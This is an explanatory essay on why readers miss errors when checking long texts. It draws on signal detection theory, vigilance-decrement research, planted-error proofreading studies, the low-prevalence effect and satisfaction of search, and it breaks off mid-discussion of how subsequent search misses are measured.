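# Why readers miss errors in long texts: the vigilance decrement and proofreading

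## Checking a text as a detection task

Proofreading means reading a text to find and correct its errors. Copy editors do it for a living, and peer reviewers of scientific papers, inspectors of software documents and people who rate long AI-written documents do something similar. All of them miss errors. One suspected cause is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which people watching for rare events catch fewer of them as time goes on. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, trace the finding to a 1948 experiment by Norman Mackworth, whose observers missed more and more of the rare irregular movements of a clock hand. Checking a long text is similar because errors are rare and the work takes a long time. But a reader also follows the meaning, and in doing so can mentally correct a mistake without noticing it or accept a false statement as true.

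Suppose a reader checks a 10,000-word report and marks 12 real errors. How good that result is depends on how many errors the report contained. Finding 12 out of 13 is very good, but finding 12 out of 120 is very poor. It also depends on how much correct text the reader marked. If the reader made 18 marks in total, the result is useful, but if the reader made 300, the author still has most of the work to do.

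A *hit* is an error the reader marks, a *miss* is an error the reader leaves unmarked, and a *false alarm* is a piece of correct text the reader marks as an error. The *detection rate*, or hit rate, is the number of hits divided by the number of errors present, so 12 hits out of 20 errors is 60%. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of pieces of correct text. Outside an experiment, the number of errors is unknown, though inspection teams can estimate it.

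### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes decisions made under uncertainty, and psychologists first used it for questions such as whether a listener had heard a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses that include medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection. When the theory is applied to proofreading, each piece of text gives the reader a weaker or stronger feeling that something is wrong. Correct text usually gives a weak feeling, though "fuchsia" looks misspelled to many people who spell well. Errors usually give a stronger one, though "form" in place of "from" may give none. If we plot how often each strength of feeling occurs, correct text and errors form two overlapping humps. The reader picks a point on the scale of strength, called the *criterion*, and marks whatever lies above it.

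Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case in which the noise (here, correct text) averages 0 on the scale and the signals (here, errors) average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the criterion at 0.5, about 93% of the signals lie above it (hits), and so does about 31% of the noise (false alarms). Raising the criterion lowers both figures, and lowering it raises both. Hits can increase while false alarms decrease only if the two distributions overlap less.

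*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations. It is 2 in this case, and 0 for a reader who cannot tell errors from correct text at all. The position of the criterion, written c, is its distance from the point where the humps cross. A positive c is conservative (few marks) and a negative c is liberal. Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

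d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

Suppose an editor finds 80% of the errors on Monday and marks 5% of the correct items. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, about 2.5, and c is about 0.4. On Friday the editor finds 60% of the errors and marks 1% of the correct items, so d′ is 0.25 + 2.33, about 2.6, and c is about 1.0. The editor misses 40% of the errors on Friday, up from 20% on Monday, because they want more evidence before marking anything, not because they are worse at telling errors from correct items. If the fall to 60% had come from worse discrimination, with c still at 0.4, d′ would have dropped to 1.3 and false alarms would have risen to about 15%.

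The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 L. H. Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that differing criteria were partly to blame, a problem that rest or better eyesight would not have fixed. Radiologists were then instructed to examine all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine only the positive ones with a conservative criterion.

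Many careful proofreaders almost never mark correct text, which makes it hard to tell a change in their sensitivity (d′) from a change in their criterion (c). Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a false-alarm rate already near zero has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. With no false alarms at all, neither measure has a finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction, which *Omit needless words* (a study of how well people judge the length of sentences) used, is to count zero false alarms as half of one. If an editor's hit rate drops from 80% to 60% with no false alarms on either day, the corrected d′ falls by 0.6 and c rises by 0.3. That split comes from the formulas, and the editor's results can't show whether sensitivity or criterion changed. This is part of why psychologists still argue over whether the vigilance decrement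 is a loss of sensitivity.

The second problem is that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov find the equal spread particularly doubtful. Yes-or-no marks cannot test it, but asking readers how sure they are of each mark can, because each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion. Without these ratings, a gap as small as the one between 2.5 and 2.6 is meaningless.

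### From misspelling to omission

Errors differ in how much information a checker must combine to notice them. The examples below come from an imaginary report on a drug trial.

| Error | Example | What the checker must put together |
|---|---|---|
| Nonword | "412 pateints" | One word and a knowledge of spelling |
| Wrong word | "The trail enrolled 412 patients" | The word and its neighbours |
| Grammar | "The patients in the control group was older" | Words several places apart |
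| Local meaning | "Few patients came forward, so the trial filled at once" | A sentence or two |
| Contradiction across pages | 412 patients on page 3, 421 on page 60 | Two distant passages, by memory or by search |
| False fact | "Aspirin is an antibiotic" | The sentence and knowledge from outside the text |
| Omission | No account of who got the drug and who the placebo | The whole text and an idea of what it should contain |

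The ordering has some support. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, sums up earlier experiments in which proofreaders did better on errors within a single word than on errors they could find only by combining several words or sentences. Noise in the room impaired the search for the second kind of error but not the first, which suggests that combining words takes attention. The ordering is not a strict ranking of difficulty, though. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, found that Danish students noticed misplaced verbs far more often than misspellings, many of which sounded just like the correct word.

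The idea that readers detect errors by a feeling of wrongness fits less well for higher-level errors, such as false facts and omissions. A reader who does not know what aspirin is has zero sensitivity to a false claim about it, however alert they are. An omission leaves no word on the page to feel wrong, so the reader has to know beforehand what the text should include. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites an earlier study in which peer reviewers of medical trials missed more omissions than they detected. A single d′ for a whole document averages over tasks that have little in common.

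### Planted errors

To compute a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors a text contains, so they usually insert the errors themselves. Shafto gave readers 350-word passages with 24 errors each: eight in spelling, eight in grammar and eight in meaning (for instance, "never" where the sense required "ever"). In half the passages, bold italics marked the errors. Readers corrected 83% of the marked errors and 59% of the unmarked ones, so having to find the errors lowered the correction rate by 24 percentage points.

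The method also works on whole documents. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. These figures are among the more realistic available because the reviewers were doing a familiar job on material of ordinary length.

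Most planted errors appear in texts with far more errors than ordinary writing. Shafto's passages have about one error for every 15 words, as do the two texts that Søby and colleagues used, with 100 errors in about 1,520 words. When the same team counted errors of these kinds in 71 Danish school essays, they found 1,354 in 127,957 words, or roughly one in 95. A reader who meets a mistake in every other line soon learns to expect more. The mix of errors also differs, since misspellings made up a fifth of the planted errors but about four fifths of those in the essays. The students detected 54% of the planted errors overall. With the types weighted as in the essays, the same detection rates would give about 38%, though this estimate is rough because the planted misspellings were of only four kinds.

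Planted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones because there are more of them, the instructions announce them, and experimenters tend to choose types that writers seldom produce. They can also be harder to detect, because a writer who has misunderstood something usually leaves traces of the confusion in several sentences, while an experimenter who swaps one word in a sound paragraph leaves only one. These differences don't provide a general correction factor, so a detection rate from planted errors is best applied only to that set of errors.

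Errors of meaning pose a further difficulty because readers may not agree that they are errors. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, had 20 sixth-graders read short stories, each with one sentence that did not belong. In a story about a day at the circus, for example, a dish fell off the dinner table and broke. In another story, the odd sentence involved a teacher, but it made sense to some children because they took the teacher to be at Sunday school. Five of the nine good readers mentioned the odd sentence in all four stories, and eight of the nine mentioned it in all three stories other than the one with the teacher.

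The same experiment shows that readers may notice an error without reporting it. After each story the children answered up to ten increasingly pointed questions. The second-to-last asked whether any sentences did not fit, and it drew out 5 of the 22 detections still possible at that stage, from children who had not yet spoken up. Winograd and Johnston list twelve reasons why a reader may not report a planted error. One is a lack of background knowledge, which is a matter of sensitivity. Two others, reluctance to criticise the experimenter and ignoring the error as a slip by the writer, look much more like a high criterion. Others, such as waiting for a later sentence to clear things up, fit neither category well.

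### Counting false alarms in prose

Laboratory tasks come in trials. A tone sounds or does not, the listener answers yes or no, and the experimenter knows how many times a false alarm could have occurred. Prose has no trials. Go back to the reader with 12 hits, and suppose that the report had 20 errors, each in a different sentence and paragraph, and that the reader also marked six correct passages. The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one piece of text:

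| Unit | Units without an error | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 9,980 | 0.06% | 3.5 |
| Sentence | 580 | 1.0% | 2.6 |
| Paragraph | 80 | 7.5% | 1.7 |

The marks on the page are the same in every row. To find contradictions, a reader has to judge pairs of statements, so even the paragraph is the wrong unit. A text of 600 sentences contains 179,700 pairs.

The 211 students tested by Søby and colleagues underlined 2,565 words that were not part of any error, or 0.8% of the 321,145 words they read. With 54% hits, that would give a d′ of about 2.5, but the two rates are in different units, since a hit is an error, which may span several words, and a false alarm is a single word. The team did not calculate d′. They also did not penalise wrong underlinings, so a student could have got full marks by underlining everything. Nobody did, though ten students underlined more correct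 words than errors.

In 1961 Egan and colleagues faced this difficulty in a hearing study, where listeners pressed a key whenever they heard a tone, without knowing how many tones to expect. They built a model to derive hit and false-alarm rates from the rate of key presses. The same difficulty arises when radiologists mark suspicious spots on a scan. Chakraborty, in *Empirical plots*, a book chapter on measuring such performance, argues against calculating the number of trials by dividing the area of the image by the area of a typical tumour, because tumours vary in size, some regions are likelier to contain them, and clinicians do not look equally hard everywhere. All three objections also apply to words on a page.

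Chakraborty's more basic point is that an experimenter knows where the tumours are and can therefore count the ones a radiologist failed to mark, but cannot count the harmless spots that the radiologist considered and rightly dismissed. In the same way, a proofreader may pause at "fuchsia", decide that it is right and read on, and the proofreader's marks will not show that decision.

Radiologists avoid this problem by counting false marks instead of calculating a false-alarm rate. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes the usual practice of plotting the detection rate against the average number of false marks per image. The nearest equivalent for prose is false marks per thousand words, and the Danish students wrongly underlined 8 words per thousand. This measure cannot be used to calculate d′, but it allows a fair comparison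 of the same readers on similar text early and late in a session. If hits and false marks both become rarer, the readers have probably become stricter about what they mark, but if hits become rarer while false marks become more common, they have probably become worse at telling errors from correct text.

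## The vigilance decrement

Most of what psychologists know about the vigilance decrement comes from people who watch displays, not people who read.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for the radar blips of German submarines. They missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a laboratory version of the job, described in See's *Vigilance* (2014). A pointer moved 0.3 inch every second around a blank clock face. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inch, and observers had to press a key when they saw this double step. Anyone expecting a double step could see it easily. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports 12 double steps in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred.

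In the two-hour sessions, observers detected about 84% of the double steps in the first half hour and 72% to 74% in each half hour after that, so misses rose from about 16 to about 27 in every 100 targets. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, puts the early fall at about 10 percent, with a more gradual decline afterwards.

Mackworth then looked for ways to prevent the fall. When observers rested for half an hour after half an hour of work, their performance recovered fully. Another group had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came, after an hour. A third group also watched a display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning had no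 effect.

In the telephone condition, the caller encouraged the subject to try harder, but the call was also the only break in a monotonous session, so Mackworth's design cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the interruption. The failure of the danger-zone warning suggests that the interruption mattered more. Psychologists often summarize these results more simply, saying that interruptions work and urging does not. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 historical review, does the same and also lists feedback among the things that reduced or removed the decline.

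Even short interruptions can help. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, observers who stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes had a much smaller fall in detection than those who worked continuously, and their reactions to a separate signal slowed much less. Noyes adds that shorter working periods helped Mackworth's observers, and that amphetamines helped them temporarily.

See describes a 40-minute simulation of air traffic control in which observers who received feedback detected more impending collisions than those who did not, with a less steep decline over time. Observers who judged their own performance did as well as those who got accurate feedback from the experimenter, although their own judgements were often wrong. False feedback from the experimenter also helped. See concludes that feedback mainly motivates people and does little to teach them what a target looks like. This has some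 relevance to proofreading, where nobody can tell the reader which errors remain.

### How fast detection falls

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, collected 37 studies of people watching for simple visual signals. The results showed no pattern when he plotted them all together, so he grouped the studies by how well observers did at the start, from 30–39% detection up to 90–99%, and drew a curve through each group by eye. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35 minutes. Later reviews repeat these figures as the standard time course.

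These figures are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. Few of the studies had properly measured detection before the watch began, so Teichner used each study's highest measurement from the first 30 minutes as its starting level. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which would make the later fall look larger than it was. Many studies also reported results in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when detection falls fastest.

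Results also vary widely around the average. Teichner found losses well above 10 points mostly in tasks that made observers follow a moving pointer, look from place to place or adjust to flashing lights, and he attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. In especially demanding tasks, detection can fall within the first few minutes. By contrast, See describes a study at the North American air defence command in which operators identified aircraft on live displays to which researchers had added simulated tracks. Detection fell with time only among operators on the midnight shift. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of current theories, reports that the steep early fall appears in group averages but rarely in individuals, so half an hour is a poor guide to when any one person should stop.

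### Stricter, less sensitive or absent

Observers who miss more targets as time passes may only have become stricter about what counts as a target, as the British psychologist Donald Broadbent suspected. In 1965 he and Margaret Gregory showed people a flash of light every 3.5 seconds, with slightly brighter flashes as the targets. After each flash, observers answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. Their sensitivity (d′) showed no sign of falling. An earlier experiment by the same pair had also found that observers became stricter, although, oddly, their hit rate did not fall.

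Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in 1963. Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand for brief pauses. The observers' d′ fell as the watch went on, even in a forced-choice test, where they had to pick one of several options and could not withhold a response.

To explain the conflict, Raja Parasuraman reviewed earlier studies in 1979 and found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly *and* observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. An event is anything the observer has to judge, whether or not it is a target. He tested the idea with sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute, in three 15-minute blocks. Some listeners had to detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant remembering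 its normal loudness. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, so listeners became stricter about reporting a target. Sensitivity fell only among listeners who compared loudness from memory at 30 sounds a minute.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the loss was more widespread. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, the team divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. The size of the effect still depended on event rate. For targets that differed physically from a remembered standard, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, but the pattern was different for letters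 and digits.

The figure of 0.73 is probably not an ordinary standardised difference, for which it would be fairly large. The team divided by the error term for the effect of time. When the same people work through the whole session, that term leaves out stable differences between them, so the result is larger than it would be if divided by the spread between people.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek raised a more basic objection in 2016. They argued that false alarms are so rare in short, easy tasks that a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the non-target words named common objects. For the other, some named creatures without four legs, and these lures were as frequent as the targets. When the researchers counted all the responses, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups.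 When they compared only targets with lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people respond to 90% of the targets and 30% of the lures early in the session, and to 80% of the targets and 17% of the lures later. Then d′ for telling targets from lures is about 1.8 both times, so only the criterion has changed. Now suppose that lures make up 5% of all the non-targets, and that the rest are objects, to which nobody ever responds. The overall false-alarm rate is 1.5% early and 0.85% late, and d′ calculated from it falls from about 3.5 to 3.2. This apparent loss of sensitivity comes only from including the easy items in the calculation.

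Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017, listing theoretical, methodological and procedural problems with this argument. *The vigilance decrement* largely sides with them because Thomson and colleagues had left out much of the older literature. It also points out that the title of Thomson and colleagues' paper limits the criticism to "modern" tasks. The objection does not seem to apply to some of the older evidence. Most of the conditions in Jane Mackworth and Taylor's experiments produced plenty of false alarms, and Parasuraman estimated d′ in his loudness experiment from confidence ratings, which give several points to calculate from. The objection is stronger against the short, easy tasks common since the 1990s.

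Someone who misses a target may not have been attending at all, a possibility Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. Lapses are hard to detect in hit and false-alarm rates because they lower both. The editor on Monday finds 80% of the errors and marks 5% of the correct items. If the editor's mind goes blank for a tenth of the items, the rates become 72% and 4.5%. Sensitivity then appears to fall from 2.5 to 2.3 and the criterion to rise from 0.4 to 0.6, although the editor judges every item they process exactly as before.

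Psychometric curves, which plot how often people respond "target" against signal strength, can separate these three changes. Lower sensitivity flattens the curve, because strong signals stand out less from weak ones. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals. Lapses make observers miss even the most obvious signals, so the curve levels off below 100%.

In 2021, McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in a task and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to data from a large study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and found evidence of more lapses instead. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies with this method have consistently found only a stricter criterion and more lapses. The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported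 change. Lapses come next, though the method is new and few teams have used it. A real loss of sensitivity remains plausible for fast tasks that depend on memory, but is doubtful elsewhere.

### Why it happens

Researchers have long disagreed about whether watching for rare targets is too demanding or too dull. According to resource theory, attention draws on a limited supply, and a monitoring task uses it up faster than it refills. Helton (2015) called this arguably the predominant view among vigilance researchers. The theory fits the finding that performance is worse when events come quickly or at unpredictable times, which leave no safe moment to rest. People also find the work hard. In studies covered by *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they generally gave monitoring tasks higher workload ratings than mental arithmetic, and in one 40-minute watch their reported fatigue rose by 120%.

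The weakness of resource theory is that nobody has established what the resource is. Some researchers have linked the decrement to changes in blood flow and metabolism in the brain, but See, who favours the theory, still calls the ambiguity troubling. Helton thinks some of the criticism arises because resource theorists haven't said clearly which resources they mean or tested the theory strictly enough. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard for the theory to explain, since a short message gives a depleted resource little time to recover. Christie and Schrater suggested in 2015 that the brain keeps a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, and draws on it when a task seems worth the effort. This could explain a sudden recovery, but it is not yet known whether sugar levels cause the decrement at all.

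Underload theories hold that people who do a monotonous task for long enough get bored and begin to do it mindlessly, or think about something else. Manly (1999) gives everyday examples of absent-minded action, such as inhaling from a pencil instead of a cigarette. In support of these theories, Ariga and Lleras (2011) found that people did better when they also had a second task, and other researchers have found that people report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on. More varied tasks can also help. In experiments by Adams and colleagues in the 1960s, observers who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decrement, though they missed many signals throughout.

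If boredom were the whole cause, harder tasks would reduce the decrement, but they often make it worse. There are also problems with the Sustained Attention to Response Task, one of the tests researchers use to study mindlessness. People see a stream of digits and press a key for every one except, say, the 3. The typical error is pressing when they should not, whereas a proofreader who misses an error fails to respond to something rare. Bedi and colleagues (2024) concluded that errors in this task reflect a readiness to respond, and that its digits are too easy to tell apart for it to be a good test of vigilance.

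Some researchers have tried to combine the two theories by arguing that people do best at an intermediate load. In 2022, Luna and colleagues found a pronounced decrement under low and high load but none in between, though others have not always replicated this result.

Thomson and colleagues proposed a different combination in 2015, the resource-control account. They assume that the amount of attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Over time, a person's control over attention declines, so more and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. This explains how a task can be both tiring and boring, since keeping attention on dull material takes effort. It does not explain why control declines. One possible reason comes from the opportunity-cost model, in which people unconsciously weigh the benefit of carrying on against the value of doing something else. Rewards improve performance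 only briefly, however, which suggests that this weighing is not the whole explanation.

The remaining explanation is that observers adjust to how rare the targets are. Teichner noted that people typically practise briefly before an experiment, with targets that come much more often than in the real session. They therefore start the session expecting too many targets. As they learn the true rate, they respond less often and miss more. In 1978, Craig examined 30 published studies and found strong support for this account. Observers tended to respond more often than there were targets at first, then move towards one response per target. Baddeley and Colquhoun's results also support it, because the criterion rose more over time when targets were rarer.

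Adjustment to the target rate explains the stricter criterion well and makes the change look sensible, but it explains other findings less well. Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour rest, though they learned nothing during it about how common the double steps were. People also slow down in the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, in which they stop a timer as soon as it appears. Every signal in that task requires a response, so there is no low target rate to adjust to.

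Neither 2025 review gives a definitive explanation. According to the historical review, no single explanation is likely to succeed, because several causes probably operate at once and to different degrees in different tasks. That seems right, since the explanations account for different parts of the evidence. Adjustment to the target rate explains the stricter criterion, and boredom or declining control explains the lapses. Depleted resources would best explain a loss of sensitivity, the change most in doubt.

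### Watching a clock and reading a page

Some researchers question whether the decrement matters outside the laboratory. Hancock has argued that experimenters create it by forcing people to keep watch. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that detection also falls among drivers of automated cars and among people doing surveillance and military monitoring. Unlike people checking a document, though, these people and Mackworth's observers have to respond to events as they happen.

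A vigilance task, as See defines it, lasts at least 30 minutes without a break, and its signals are weak but visible to someone who is looking for them. The signals are rare and unpredictable, and the observer's actions don't affect when they appear. Checking a long report is similar in most respects, but it differs in how long the errors stay visible, who sets the pace and whether the checker can look again.

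Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas a misspelling stays on the page. In a 1970 experiment by Warm, Loeb and Alluisi, people detected fewer than 25% of signals that lasted half a second and almost all of those that lasted four seconds. Duration also affects the decrement. Teichner found losses not far outside the usual range when a clock hand paused for 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but very large losses when the pauses were shorter. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not fall at all for signals that stay in view. Proofreading may still show a decrement, because a reader's eyes rest on most words for only a fraction of a second, and so the reader sees a misspelling only briefly.

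A reader also sets the pace. In the laboratory, fast event rates increase the decrement, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that people do better when they control the event rate. A reader can slow down for a difficult table or stop for a minute without missing anything. But a tired or bored reader can also speed up, which raises the event rate again.

The last difference is that readers can look back. An observer who misses a double step cannot recover it, but a reader can reread a paragraph, or compare a number with one on an earlier page without relying on memory. However, a reader who hasn't planned a second pass has reason to return only to errors they already half suspect.

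These freedoms also make a decrement harder to measure. In the clock test, every observer saw the same number of events per minute, so a loss of attention could appear only as slower responses or more misses. A reader whose attention is falling can slow down and keep finding errors, or keep up the pace and miss more of them, so a study of reading has to record time per page as well as errors found.

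## Rare errors, and errors missed after the first one is found

Readers may miss an error because the text contains very few, or because they have just found another one. Someone who reads page after page without meeting a mistake may stop expecting any, and someone who spots a misspelling may overlook the wrong word beside it. If rarity causes misses, readers should catch a larger share of the errors in a text that contains more of them, but if finding one error makes them miss the next, they should catch a smaller share.

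### Ahr's proofreading experiment

By the 1950s psychologists had evidence that people watching displays detect a larger share of the signals when signals are common. In a simulated radar search by Deese and Ormond, observers detected 46% of the targets when ten appeared per hour and 88% when forty did. In a 1959 master's thesis at the University of New Mexico, *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, Ahr tested whether the same holds for proofreading.

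Ahr used a 15-page typescript of a chapter on the geography of Canada, chosen because it was readable but not gripping. The six versions had 6, 9, 15, 30, 60 or 120 typing errors per five pages, and 36 students read each version. A third of the errors left out a letter ("yor" for "your"), a third swapped two neighbouring letters, and a third replaced one letter with another ("wark" for "work"). Ahr placed the errors using random numbers. The 216 students marked each error they saw with an X, could go through the text only once, and were not told how they were doing.

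For the first ten pages, every group stayed at one density. The students detected these shares of the errors:

| Errors per five pages | Pages 1–5 | Pages 6–10 | Pages 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69% | 73% | 71% |
| 9 | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 15 | 87% | 70% | 78% |
| 30 | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| 60 | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| 120 | 81% | 77% | 79% |

Readers at the lowest density missed 29% of errors, about twice the rate of readers at 30 errors per five pages. The differences between the groups were statistically significant in both blocks. Ahr thought that readers who keep finding errors come to expect more and so notice them more easily. To explain the dip in detection at the highest densities, he suggested that attention lapses briefly after each find. He took this idea from Mackworth's clock experiments, in which observers detected 74% of signals that came within a minute of the last one and 80%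 of those that came after five to ten minutes.

These results are less solid than the significance tests suggest, because all 36 students in a group read the same errors. At the lowest density there were only six errors in five pages, so a single error that everyone overlooked would have lowered the group's detection rate by 17 percentage points. Some errors were harder to find than others. Over all 15 pages, students found 88% of the replaced letters, 80% of the swapped ones and 74% of the omissions. Ahr balanced these three types across the groups, but not the difficulty of the particular words. Detection also varied between page blocks when density stayed the same, rising from 66% to 80% in the group with nine errors per five pages and falling from 87% to 70% in the group with fifteen. These swings are about as large as the effect of density, which Ahr called stable.

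For the last five pages, Ahr changed the error density, giving a third of each group 6 errors, another third 30, and the rest 120. Averaged over the earlier groups, these thirds found 75%, 74% and 80% of the errors, and the differences were not significant. The density of the first ten pages had no significant effect either, although students from the three denser versions found 79% of the errors and those from the three sparser versions 74%. Both tests narrowly missed the 5% threshold, so the results don't rule out a modest effect. They do cast doubt on the advantage of 30 errors per five pages, because the 12 students who stayed at that density found 71% of the errors in the last five pages, whereas their whole group had found 86% in the first ten. These students may have been tired, or the last five pages may have contained harder errors.

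The thesis also does not show why readers at low density missed more. A stricter criterion should have made false marks rarer too, but the groups made between 124 and 229 false marks over the first ten pages, roughly three to six per student, with no steady trend. The group with 6 errors per five pages made 181 and the group with 60 made 174. Ahr did not record reading times, so the students whose texts had few errors may also have read faster.

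Even Ahr's version with the fewest errors has a high error rate compared with a published book. It has 6 errors in five typed pages, or roughly one in 200 words at about 250 words a page. That is about half the rate that Søby and colleagues found in Danish school essays. An edited report might have one error in several thousand words, far below the range that Ahr tested.

### Rare targets in visual search

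Much stronger evidence about rarity comes from visual search, in which people look at one display after another and report whether each contains a target. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner lowered the share of displays containing a target, called *prevalence*, from 50% to 1% in a search resembling airport baggage screening. Misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other teams have since found this *low-prevalence effect* with arrays of letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

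One leading account holds that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they also stop searching sooner. When "no target" is the right answer on 99 displays out of 100, they learn to give it quickly, and when a target is present they sometimes answer before they have looked at it.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. The criterion was much stricter at low prevalence, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and it shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which is compatible with no difference.

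The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a pattern that appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions, because the publications did not report enough data.

For proofreading, their most relevant result is that the shift was larger, by almost a full standard deviation, in studies that told people after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. In some tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the shift disappeared without feedback. When people sort single items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, leading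 them to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. Proofreaders seldom learn what they have missed, so their criterion probably shifts less than in experiments with feedback. This may be why false marks in Ahr's study did not become rarer at low density.

Early quitting also works differently in text. A searcher decides when to leave each display, but a proofreader is supposed to read every line, so quitting early would mean leaving a word before checking its letters or skimming a paragraph that looks clean. In *No stone unturned*, people searching for a letter on the sides of cubes uncovered as many sides when targets were rare as when they were common. Early quitting may not explain missed rare targets in every visual search either, since *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that explanation for displays that change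 while people watch them.

Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. The last block of Ahr's experiment was similar but had no feedback. Some readers went from pages with many errors to pages with few, and their small advantage was not significant.

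A newer remedy is to scatter displays with known targets through the session and tell people how they did on them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses. When people searched for both Ts and Os, however, the gain for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items resembling the frequent target, rather than inspecting more items or lowering their criterion for reporting a target. Planting misspellings in a report might therefore help proofreaders find other misspellings, but not wrong dates.

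### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s radiologists began to report that someone who had found one abnormality on an X-ray was more likely to miss another. They supposed that readers were satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking, so they called the effect *satisfaction of search*. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, about 30 years passed before anyone tested the idea. Berbaum and colleagues then compared how well radiologists detected a real abnormality on chest X-rays with and without a simulated nodule added. Misses that follow a first finding may account for up to a third of certain radiological reading errors.

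Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, extended the research to people without medical training. In the usual task, people look for Ts among shapes that resemble Ls. Some Ts are dark and easy to see, while others are pale. After finding a dark T, people tend to miss a pale one in the same display. Over ten experiments, Fleck and colleagues found that this effect depended on several factors, such as how common each kind of target was. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff later introduced the name *subsequent search misses*, which does not assume that satisfaction is the cause.

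### How large the effect is

It seems natural to measure the effect by taking the displays in which people found the dark T first and comparing how often they went on to find the pale one with how often they find a pale T on its own. But this comparison can show an effect where there is none. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, explain why with an example. Suppose that people find target A 65% of the time when it is alone and target B 90% of the time, and that finding one has no influence on finding the other. Then they find both in 58.5% of the displays that contain both, and only B in 31.5%. Suppose also that when they find both, they find B first 80% of the time. The displays in which they find B and then A make up 46.8% of the total (0.8 × 58.5%). The usual calculation for A after B is therefore

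46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5) ≈ 60%

This is five points below the 65% for A alone, although B had no influence on A. The calculation produces this false drop because it leaves out every display in which people found A first, and A tended to be easy to see in those displays.

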